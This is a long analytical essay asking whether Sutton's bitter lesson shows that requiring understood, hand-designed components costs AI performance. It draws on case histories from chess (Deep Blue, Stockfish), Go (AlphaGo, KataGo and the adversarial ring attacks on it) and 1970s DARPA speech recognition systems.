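# The bitter lesson as evidence about the cost of hand-designed, understood components

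## What the bitter lesson claims about human knowledge in AI systems

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton named it in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), drawing on 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), and researchers have argued about Sutton's essay ever since.

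Many people would like AI systems to consist of parts that people designed and can explain, so that engineers can find and correct faults. Sutton did not discuss how much performance this would sacrifice if the bitter lesson is right. The answer depends on exactly what he claimed, because people in this debate use "human understanding" to mean either understanding the task or understanding the program.

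### Sutton's four observations

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this as a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI researchers have mostly worked as if compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run a system, were constant. If it were, building in human knowledge of the task would be one of the few ways to make a program better. But Sutton estimates that available compute grows massively over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

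Sutton then makes four observations about the history of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. He calls the lesson bitter because this approach succeeded over the one researchers preferred.

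Sutton thinks built-in knowledge holds progress back because using knowledge conflicts in practice with using compute, though he grants that it need not. He gives three reasons: time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become psychologically committed to one approach, and knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to speed up with general methods. Only the third reason is about the systems themselves rather than the researchers, and Sutton gives it a single sentence. This matters for anyone using his lesson to estimate how much a certain kind of component holds a system back.

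Sutton thinks two methods, search and learning, scale without an obvious limit. Search means generating candidate moves or solutions and testing them. Learning means adjusting a program's internal numbers to fit data or experience. Both improve with more compute, without a redesign, because a search can go deeper and a learning program can take in more examples. In games, a learning program can also generate its own examples by playing against itself.

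Sutton's last point is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He thinks designers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover these things. This does not follow from the four observations, because someone could accept the whole historical record and still think that the contents of minds are fairly simple, but easier to learn than to write down. Sutton's own examples also include built-in structure, meaning assumptions about the task that designers fix in a system before it learns (also called inductive biases). He says modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in an image, and certain invariances.

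### Weak and strong methods

The dispute is much older than the essay. AI researchers used to call a method "weak" if it needed little knowledge of the task, and "strong" if it relied mainly on specific knowledge. Exhaustive search is the extreme case of a weak method. If a program can check whether an answer is correct, it can in principle solve the problem by trying every candidate, but the number of candidates usually grows so fast with the size of the problem that the search would never finish. Search and learning, the two methods Sutton favours, were both early research topics. Marvin Minsky's early survey of the field divided its problems into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction.

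By 1965 the main AI programs shared one technique, heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to decide which candidates to try next. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how some researchers, in reaction, came to believe that the essence of intelligence lay in large amounts of highly specific knowledge. By the mid-1970s they were announcing a paradigm shift. Newell dates this dispute, "search versus knowledge", from 1965 to 1980.

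Working systems supported the case for building knowledge into programs. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from its specialist knowledge and only very secondarily from its method of inference, so programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". His opening example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at a medical centre in San Francisco. Its knowledge of the subject consisted of 55 if-then rules. One of them concluded, with a stated strength of 0.9, that a patient had emphysema if four conditions on the measurements held. Engineers extracted the rules from one expert with the help of 100 cases, using less than 50 hours of his time. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with human diagnoses roughly 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close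 a match the team required. That is a very good result for so little effort on a narrow task in 1977, and it is what one would expect from Sutton's second observation.

By 1980, Newell thought the dispute between search and knowledge was moot. Heuristic search kept appearing in knowledge-based programs, and the programs without it were solving problems that were very easy given the knowledge built into them. By 1975, successful chess programs were examining a million positions per move. He concluded that an intelligent system needs to search through possible solutions and also search its own stored knowledge for guidance. Newell had helped to establish heuristic search and openly called himself a partisan, so his verdict is not neutral. *A Universal Weak Method*, by Laird and Newell, went further and proposed that weak methods may be the basic methods of all intelligent systems, with task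 knowledge determining which kind of search behaviour appears. Sutton reopened the question in 2019, after Newell had recorded it as something like a draw, and could cite four more decades of cheaper computation.

### The soft and the hard reading

Readers disagree about how much Sutton claimed. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) distinguishes a soft reading from a hard one. (LLMs are large language models, the programs behind current chatbots.) On the soft reading, approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation. On the hard reading, scale is all you need.

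The soft reading compares the past results of two families of methods, so a person can accept it and still think that the next advance needs a new idea. The hard reading is a claim about what is sufficient. Rogers doubts that many researchers in language processing are seriously committed to it, because current models make factual errors and have other faults that nobody knows how to fix. Some people have bet on something close to it, though. Michael Nielsen, a self-described non-expert who wrote notes on the essay, quotes the writer Gwern Branwen's description of OpenAI as staking its future on the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that simple learning algorithms on large, simple networks will yield powerful capabilities as compute grows.

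Sutton's wording falls somewhere between the two. He writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation", which sounds uncompromising. But he also wants researchers to look for better meta-methods, and he says that compute helped in speech and games only once someone had found a way to use it. More recently he has called it an open question whether language models, which are trained on so much human writing, are an example of the lesson.

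Nielsen raises a problem for both readings. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, but he gives no time scale. "Ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the claim is of little help to an engineer choosing a design for the next decade.

### From built-in knowledge to understood components

A component is hand-designed if people specified its content, such as its features, rules or numerical weights. It is understood if people can explain and predict how it works, whether or not people designed it. The cost of understanding is the performance lost, or the extra compute needed, because a component must be understood.

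An argument from the bitter lesson to a high cost of understanding would run like this:

1. General methods with more compute overtook knowledge-based systems in several fields.
2. The losing systems consisted of components that people understood, and the winning systems did not.
3. The losing systems lost for that reason.
4. So requiring understood components costs performance, and the cost grows as compute grows.

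Sutton asserts the first step and spends most of the essay defending it. He also offers a cause for the defeats, but his cause is built-in knowledge, and the third step needs the cause to be understood components. He gives no argument for the second and fourth steps. When he writes that chess researchers relied on "human understanding", he means their understanding of chess, which they wrote into their programs. He does not discuss whether anyone understood the finished programs. His remark about the complexity of minds comes closest, since it suggests that whatever a learner discovers will be hard to summarise. But he uses it as a reason for designers not to write that content in by hand, and he does not discuss what would be lost by requiring that people be able to explain it afterwards.

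Game-tree search shows that the two properties need not go together. To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on down to some depth. An evaluation function then scores each position at the bottom of the tree. The program works back up, assuming that it will pick the highest score on its own turns and that the opponent will pick the lowest, and plays the move with the best resulting score. This method is general because it works for any two-player game with known rules and a visible board, and more compute lets it look further ahead. People designed it, understand it completely, and can prove that it returns the best move relative to the scores at the bottom. Sutton counts this kind of search among the winners, so the second step is not true in general. At most, it holds for systems whose strength lies in what they have learned.

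PUFF, by contrast, gives some support to the idea that knowledge-based systems consisted of understood parts. People wrote every rule, and Feigenbaum made it an explicit aim of such work that users should be able to follow the program's inferences. Yet he also reports that the expert was sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from his own rules. With 55 rules, the team could trace and fix such errors. With many thousands of interacting rules, people could easily fail to understand a system they had designed by hand.

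Current systems also combine human design with learning. The online essay *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* describes the bitter lesson as a pattern in which a simpler, more general model periodically replaces human design effort with automated optimisation. It lists what stayed the same from the earliest deep image networks to the language model GPT-3, starting with a human-designed architecture and training algorithm. Explaining these designed parts does not explain what the system learned in training.

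The most direct argument for the fourth step comes from outside the bitter-lesson debate. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) argues that people can only understand something compact, that systems with broad, human-like abilities are hard to compress, and that compressed approximations tend to perform badly in complex domains. A person recognises roughly 30,000 categories of objects, for instance, and knows a good deal about each. If this is right, an understandable substitute for a broadly capable system will perform worse. However, the argument is about understanding everything a network has learned. It leaves open how much a designer would lose by requiring that particular parts be understood, such as the search procedure that uses a learned evaluation function. Breiman, Rudin and others have disputed for years whether accuracy and interpretability conflict at all.

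### Three ways to measure the cost

"Costs performance" can mean three things. The performance gap is the difference in results between two systems that use the same compute. The compute multiplier is how many times more compute the understood system needs to match the other one. The crossover point is the level of compute, or of data, at which a general method overtakes a system with more built-in structure. Sutton's second, third and fourth observations together amount to the claim that a crossover point exists and that AI research has repeatedly reached it.

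The error of a learning system often falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose that with compute C, a general system has error a·C^(−α) and a system of understood components has error b·C^(−β). The performance gap is then b·C^(−β) − a·C^(−α). The multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the understood system needs to match the general system's error, is (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β − 1). The two systems have equal error at the crossover point, where C = (a/b)^(1/(α − β)).

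With the invented values a = 10, b = 1, α = 1/2 and β = 1/4, the understood system starts out ahead but improves more slowly.

| Compute | Error, general system | Error, understood system | Performance gap | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.32 | −0.68 | 1/100 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 10,000 |

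Below the crossover point, at 10,000 units, the cost of understanding is negative. Beyond it, in the last two rows, the multiplier climbs from 100 to 10,000 while the gap in error shrinks, so the cost grows by the first measure and falls by the second. The claim in the fourth step, that the cost grows with compute, is therefore unclear unless it specifies the measure. The multiplier stays constant at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows without limit if α is larger.

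A single figure at one scale is not enough to distinguish these cases. For example, *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reports a "modest interpretability tax" for a language model at the scale of GPT-2, which is small by current standards. Fitting whole curves is more informative. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compares interpretable models with their ordinary counterparts, trained across three orders of magnitude of compute, and finds that the interpretable design shifted the exponents slightly. Even a small shift in an exponent makes the multiplier change with scale, so the shift's direction and size matter more than the gap at any one point.

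Crossover points are harder to find from history, because we can't see how a different method would have done at the time. Nielsen guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that if someone had tried the approach of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by self-play, in 1997, it would have lost badly to Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion that year. That is, he guesses that the compute of 1997 was below the crossover point for those two designs. Each crossover point is specific to a pair of systems and moves whenever someone improves either one. If the two curves have equal exponents, they never cross, and if the exponents are nearly equal, they may cross only at an amount of compute that nobody will ever buy.

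## Case histories from chess and Go

Sutton's first example is chess. By his account, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 through massive, deep search, which dismayed most computer chess researchers because they had worked on methods that used human understanding of the game. His next example, Go, followed about twenty years later. Both games make good cases because playing strength is easy to measure, and because we can consider a program's search and its evaluation separately, asking who designed each and whether anyone understands it.

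### Deep Blue

*Deep Blue*, a 2001 paper by the machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, describes a 30-processor IBM computer that controlled 480 custom chess chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the system averaged 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could look about 12 plies ahead along every line of play (a ply is one move by one player). It followed forcing sequences, such as runs of checks, to about 40 plies, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999).

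People specified Deep Blue's very large evaluation function. Each chip scored a position in up to two stages. A fast stage took one clock cycle and added up the values of the pieces, adjusted for the squares they stood on. If that score was not decisive, a slow stage scanned the board column by column for features such as king safety, pawn structure, pins and trapped pieces. The chips recognised about 8,000 features, each with a weight that the team could adjust. Some were very specific, such as a rule Nielsen picks out about a rook standing behind one of its own pawns. If that pawn may be able to capture an enemy pawn, the rook gets about half the credit it would get for an open column. Deep Blue's builders thought this rule was critically important in the second game of the match.

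The custom hardware also removed the tradeoff between chess knowledge and search speed that Sutton's argument relies on. In an ordinary chess program, each added piece of knowledge takes time to compute, so a better evaluation function can slow the search so much that the program plays worse. Campbell and colleagues explain that evaluation on their chips took a fixed time, however many features it used. But nobody could add a feature to a finished chip, and the team found it difficult to tune so many weights.

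An earlier version of Deep Blue, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, had lost to Kasparov in 1996 by 4 games to 2. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. They added some of the new features to fix specific mistakes in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Because the hardware and the evaluation function changed together, we can't tell from the two matches how much each contributed. But Campbell and colleagues judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the evaluation function. Hsu reports that more software work could have made the system two to four times faster, but that the team worked on chess knowledge instead. In his slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster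 While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, he describes search speed as apparently necessary, doubts that it is enough, and ranks the chip's speed second to the amount of chess knowledge on it.

This makes Deep Blue a mixed case. Sutton is right that imitating how people think about chess was a losing approach. Hsu recalls that early programs tried it, and that Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, first showed that an emphasis on speed might work better. But Deep Blue won with a hand-designed evaluation function as well as search. The match is therefore evidence that a chess program needed a lot of compute, but it is very little evidence of how much the hand-designed knowledge limited its play, because no version of Deep Blue played without that knowledge.

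### Stockfish and its two evaluation functions

Stockfish, a free chess program built by volunteers, allows a much cleaner comparison. For about three years it included both a hand-written evaluation function and a small neural network, and users could switch between them while keeping the same search.

The hand-written function computed a score from chess concepts such as material, mobility, king safety and passed pawns. Most terms had one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blended the two as pieces left the board. Volunteers proposed terms and tested them on Fishtest, a system that plays tens of thousands of games between two versions of the program. People could read the resulting function, and a website, the Stockfish Evaluation Guide, broke down the score of any position into its terms.

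The network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), was first developed for programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In the first Stockfish version, each input stood for a combination such as "my king is on this square and an enemy knight is on that one". There were 64 king squares and 641 possible values for the rest, which made 41,024 inputs for each side, with at most 30 active at any time. For each active input, the first layer added a column of learned numbers to a running total. An ordinary move changes only a few inputs, so the program can subtract one column and add another instead of recomputing the total. Three small layers then turned the totals into a score. Developers trained the network on millions of positions to match the scores from a search of moderate depth, so it learned to approximate the result of a search without running one. Those scores came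 largely from Stockfish's own searches, so some of the hand-written knowledge probably passed into the first networks.

Chess programmers measure strength in Elo points. Under the usual formula, a player who leads by R points should score 1/(1 + 10^(−R/400)) per game, which is about 64 percent for a lead of 100 points and 85 percent for 300. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported that the version with a neural-network evaluation finished about 93 points ahead of the version with the hand-written one over 60,000 fast games, and about 89 points ahead over 40,000 games with more processing power. Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* says that the engine typically searches roughly half as many positions per second with the network as without it. Stockfish therefore improved by using more compute on each position and searching fewer of them, which is almost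 the opposite of the brute-force lesson that people often draw from Deep Blue.

The developers kept the hand-written function for a while in a minor role. Later that month, they began to use the network only when material was fairly even and the faster hand-written function otherwise. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, an encyclopedia page on the engine, this gained about 20 Elo. They froze the hand-written code and hoped its ideas would help improve the network or the search, but this didn't happen. When they proposed to delete it, in a message reprinted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), it made up roughly a quarter of the program. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the measured loss from deleting it was between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo.

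Sources disagree on when Stockfish removed its hand-written evaluation function. The Chess Programming Wiki attributes the removal to version 16, which it dates to 30 June 2023. *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023) dates the deletion from the development version to 11 July, eleven days later. The first official release without the function was therefore 16.1, in February 2024, and its release note lists the removal.

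Version 16 still contained both functions, so people could keep comparing them. *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, March 2025) reports a test in which version 16 used its handcrafted evaluation (HCE) to play 14,000 games, 1,000 against each of 14 other programs, with three minutes per game plus one second per move. It earned a rating of 3484 on Pohl's list, 295 points below the 3779 of the same version with the network. The two modes did not play each other in this test, and Pohl uses openings that favour one side to reduce draws, which tends to stretch rating differences. The Stockfish documentation gives a difference of about 250 points.

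Jörg Oster, a contributor to Stockfish, objected that the comparison was unfair to the hand-written function, because the developers had tuned the search to work with the network since 2020. Another user pointed out that Pohl's list already rated the final Stockfish built around the hand-written function, at 3470. That is 14 points below version 16 in hand-written mode, so three years of search changes did not weaken the old function. A user in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* found a gain of 30 to 40 points in fast games. This answers only part of the objection, because the hand-written function would presumably have gained more if developers had spent those three years improving it and tuning the search for it.

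The gap grew from about 90 Elo points in 2020 to 250 or more, while the hand-written mode stayed the same. In that time the network received new designs, far more training data and most of the volunteers' attention, so the growth does not show how the gap changes with compute alone. If doubling the thinking time adds 50 to 100 Elo, a common rule of thumb that depends a lot on the time limit, the hand-written mode would need roughly 8 to 60 times as long to close the final gap. That is a large disadvantage in a competition between programs, but it would matter much less to someone who only wanted to beat every human player, which the hand-written mode could do easily.

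Some users wanted something other than playing strength. In Soszynski's thread, the developer of a program derived from Stockfish called the removal a very bad idea. He argued that the old terms matched the concepts in strategy books, so a user could switch them on and off to imitate a human opponent of a given level, or compare their evaluation with the network's to learn why a move was good. He conceded that the network was stronger.

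Pohl's figure of 295 points measures the loss from using a component that was both hand-designed and understood instead of one that was neither. Chess offers no equally strong test of an evaluation function that a machine learned and people understand, so we can't tell from chess whether the points were lost because the component was hand-designed or because it was understandable.

The developers also kept designing parts of the network by hand. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added "threat inputs", which a developer's note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) defines as pairs of pieces in which one attacks the square where the other stands. Any chess player would recognise these relations, but a network given only piece positions would have to learn them itself, and a small network that must run very fast has little capacity for that. Stockfish's release note claims a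 gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17, though that includes changes to the search. People chose the inputs, but training set what each one is worth, so this was not a return to the old method. The training scores for over 100 billion positions came from the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

Developers soon removed some of this hand-designed structure. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726* (2026) records that a developer deleted the inputs for threats against a king in February 2026, which saved 13 megabytes. Stockfish 19 then removed redundant threat inputs, added new ones for pairs of pawns, and retired a second, smaller network that had taken over the quick scoring of decided positions from the hand-written function. The strongest chess programs still contain human ideas, but developers keep each one only as long as test games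 show that it helps.

### From hand-written Go programs to AlphaGo

Deep Blue's method was much harder to apply to Go. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and there is no equivalent of counting material, because the value of a stone depends on whether the group around it will survive. Programs of the 1980s and 1990s therefore relied on knowledge of the game. They matched the board against libraries of patterns, ran small local searches to see whether groups could be captured, and combined the results with hand-written rules. These programs were weak: in 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller, a strong amateur, beat one of the best, Many Faces of Go, after giving it a 29-stone head start.

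Monte Carlo tree search changed this from 2006. It evaluates a position by playing many games from it to the end, at first with nearly random moves, and counting the wins. The program repeatedly walks down the tree of positions it has already examined, adds a new position at the bottom, plays a game out from there, and updates the win counts of every position along the path. *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) chooses the path by picking the move with the highest value of w/n + c·√(ln N / n), where n is the number of tries that move has had, w is its wins, N is the number of visits to the position and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that have had few tries. As N grows, the search concentrates on the best move.

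Monte Carlo tree search needs no evaluation function, and it improves steadily with compute. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, beat a professional with a nine-stone head start. By 2013 Crazy Stone had beaten a professional with a four-stone head start. This fits Sutton's pattern fairly closely, since a general search replaced decades of hand-written judgement. But the programs soon came to use human knowledge too. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, improved it with move patterns whose weights he fitted to records of human games, and MoGo's developers wrote small patterns to make its random games more realistic.

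DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained one network to predict human moves from about 30 million positions played on an online server. They improved a copy of it through self-play, then trained another network to predict who would win from a given position. The search used the move predictor to decide which moves to try, and scored positions by combining the winner predictor with fast simulated games. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. It evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov because, as with Stockfish, better evaluation replaced much of the search.

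AlphaGo had a good deal of human knowledge built into it. One of its networks was trained to predict human moves, and its inputs included hand-designed features, such as how many empty points surround a group and whether a certain capturing sequence works. These features helped only slightly, raising the share of human moves the network predicted from 55.7 percent, using the board and move history alone, to 57.0 percent. The human games also helped the search. A copy of the network improved by self-play beat the original when they played without search, but the original worked better inside the search. The DeepMind team suspected that this was because human players consider a wider variety of promising moves, which gives the search more good moves to explore.

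### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games and the hand-designed features. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which starts with random weights and learns only by playing itself. For each move it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by its network. It then trains the network to predict the search's preferred move and the eventual winner. The improved network strengthens the next search, which supplies better training targets.

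The following table uses the ratings from that paper. A TPU is a Google chip for neural networks.

| Program | Learned from | Hardware in play | Elo | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 online against professionals |
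| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play only | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

After three days of training, a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a simpler search, so the score does not prove that human knowledge held AlphaGo Lee back, as people often claim. AlphaGo Master gives a better comparison because it used the new network design and training method but kept the human games and hand-designed features. Master was rated 1,119 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, and the full-size AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master. Neither comparison holds everything else equal, but on these figures better methods and more training mattered more than removing the human knowledge.

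DeepMind also trained one network on human games and an identical one by self-play. The human-trained network was better at first, and it stayed better at predicting human moves, but the self-play network overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Observed crossovers like this are rare in this debate. The two networks did not have equal resources, though. The human games supplied about 30 million positions, and DeepMind could not generate more on demand. Self-play produced 4.9 million games in three days. At around 200 moves a game and 1,600 search steps a move, that comes to more than a trillion search steps. Self-play led to stronger play, but it took far more computation than learning to play decently from human games.

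AlphaZero applied the same method to three games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) generated games on 5,000 TPUs for 9 hours in chess, 12 hours in shogi and 13 days in Go. In Go, AlphaZero won 61 percent of its games against an AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, whose evaluation function was still entirely hand-written, and won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million.

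AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, beat an engine built on decades of human refinement. Stockfish then adopted a learned evaluation function but kept its own search. Its developers say it now dominates chess engine tournaments and searches over 500 million positions a second on the fastest machines. Its current network learns from the evaluations of Leela, which follows the AlphaZero approach. Stockfish therefore uses more human knowledge than AlphaZero but less than earlier engines.

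### What people still supplied

The DeepMind team listed the knowledge of Go built into AlphaGo Zero. The search used the rules to generate legal moves and score finished games. The network treated the board as a 19-by-19 grid, which suits a game about neighbouring points. Training also exploited the fact that a rotated or reflected Go position is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero dropped the use of symmetry because chess positions don't have this property.

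The list covers knowledge of Go but not what people knew about building AI systems. AlphaGo Zero's designers chose a network with residual connections, which let a layer pass its input forward unchanged and make very deep networks easier to train. In their tests, this choice added over 600 Elo. Using one network to predict both moves and winners, rather than two, added about another 600. Each gain was larger than the rating gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. These are general ideas about learning, which Sutton's advice allows, but they still came from people. KataGo, a later open-source Go program, gained further from structure and features specific to Go.

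People also designed the search, and it was the part they understood best. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. Removing search would have lowered the rating by 2,130 points, far more than any other single change in the series. Go programs became weaker when people wrote the evaluation of positions by hand, but stronger when people wrote a procedure that could use more compute.

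Understanding the search does not make the whole program understood. One can explain how the search combines the network's estimates and inspect the tree to see which line led the program to choose a move. But every number in the tree comes from a network with millions of learned weights. If the network misjudges a type of position, the search will pass on the mistake unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the consequence.

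### Programs that beat superhuman Go systems

Go programs do make such mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's network and had the opponent learn from games against it. The opponent's search used the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones. It took less than 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

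A program trained to attack KataGo won more than 97 percent of its games against it, at settings that make KataGo stronger than any human. Ordinary amateurs can beat the attacking program. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo predicts an almost certain win until shortly before it loses the entire ring. More search reduced the problem, but the attacker still won roughly 70 percent of the time when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, far beyond normal use. People can also learn the method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo with no computer's help during play. The attacking program also won a few percent of its games against two other AlphaZero-style programs that it had never trained against, so the weakness is probably not unique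 to KataGo.

Attempts to repair it have had limited success. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developers had added many positions with such rings to its training data. The researchers trained KataGo over several rounds, each time against a new attacker. They also replaced the convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The defended programs generally resisted the attacks they had already faced. But newly trained attackers beat all three, winning roughly 80 to 90 percent of games at the settings tested, and most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring. The transformer's losses suggest that convolution's trouble following a chain of stones around a loop, one natural explanation for the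 weakness, is not the whole cause.

Elo ratings cannot capture this kind of weakness. The formula gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference, so it assumes that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. But KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so no three ratings can predict all three results. A rating is also an average over the opponents a player has met, and neither professionals nor other programs had used the ring attack. The 100–0 and 89–11 scores are therefore good evidence about typical play but almost no evidence about the worst case, and the same is true of the 295-point gap between Stockfish's two modes.

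These attacks give some support to the argument for understood components. A short hand-written routine can tell exactly which stones in a ring are connected and how many empty points surround them, which is the sort of fact KataGo misjudges. But programs with hand-designed evaluation functions could be exploited too. Hsu recalls that in 1984 the chess master David Levy beat Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was, 4–0 by playing to typical computer weaknesses, and that Kasparov found the gaps in the 1996 Deep Blue after four games.

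Hsu's team could connect a weakness to missing chess knowledge, add a feature for it, and change the weights between games of the 1997 match, though six games against one opponent is a weak test of whether this closed the gaps. KataGo's developers knew which kind of position the program got wrong, but had no rule or weight they could correct. They could only train on more examples, and the next attacker found another version of the same mistake.

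## Case histories from speech recognition, vision and language

The chess case doesn't show whether Stockfish's old evaluation function was weaker because people had written it or because they understood it. Speech recognition helps to separate the two explanations. Researchers first replaced hand-written rules with statistical models, whose parameters were learned from recordings but still had meanings that people could state. Decades later, they replaced parts of those models with deep neural networks.

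### The DARPA speech programme

Sutton's account of speech recognition starts with a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. He says that statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which did much more computation, beat methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Reports by the programme's own researchers contradict his claim about which methods won.

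In 1971 a study group chaired by Newell set the programme's goals. Within five years, a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary and an artificial grammar, with errors in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. According to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, a review that Raj Reddy and James Baker helped to write, the group recommended using many more sources of knowledge, at six levels from sound to meaning. The programme was therefore a large investment in built-in knowledge.

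Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay-II followed this advice closely. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues) describes its independent programs, called knowledge sources. One classified stretches of sound, another proposed words, and another checked word sequences against the grammar. Each posted its guesses, with a credibility rating, on a shared store called the blackboard, where a new guess could trigger other programs. A scheduler chose which guess to extend next. In the paper's worked example, a user asks a document database "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The system also builds phrases beginning "Are Reddy and" before a stopping rule selects the correct sentence.

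Harpy, which Bruce Lowerre built at the same university, used much of the same knowledge in a different form. It had a hand-written grammar, a graph of possible pronunciations for each word, and hand-written rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A separate program took 13 hours of computer time to compile all this into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network was a permitted sentence, spelled out in sounds. To recognise speech, Harpy matched the sound segments one by one against the network, kept the best path to each node, and dropped any path that scored too far below the best one overall. This method, called beam search, typically needed to match only about 3 percent of the nodes.

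Erman and colleagues reproduce a comparison of the four final systems. Semantic error is the share of sentences a system misinterpreted. The branching factor is roughly the number of words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System (1976) | Semantic error | Millions of instructions per second of speech | Branching factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
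| Hearsay-II | 9% or 26%, by grammar | 85 | 33 or 46 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 92 | 105 |

HWIM and SDC had much harder grammars, so their results are not comparable with the others. Hearsay-II's figures come from 22 sentences by one speaker, so 9 percent is two sentences. But Harpy and Hearsay-II had the same task, and the Hearsay-II team accepted that Harpy was faster and more accurate. They thought this was probably because Harpy was efficient enough to keep considering doubtful guesses for longer, it had better rules for the junctions between words, and its developers had tuned it much more. Only the first of these causes is about search, and the second is that Harpy had more hand-written knowledge.

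The programme did produce a system based on hidden Markov models, Baker's Dragon, which was first demonstrated in 1974. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports that Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against 69 percent for Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II. Dragon was also 5 to 10 times slower than Hearsay-I, because it examined every path through its network. Lowerre then studied which design choices in these two systems mattered. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), explains that Harpy kept Dragon's single network but dropped the transition probabilities that made it a Markov model. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* also names Harpy as the winner.

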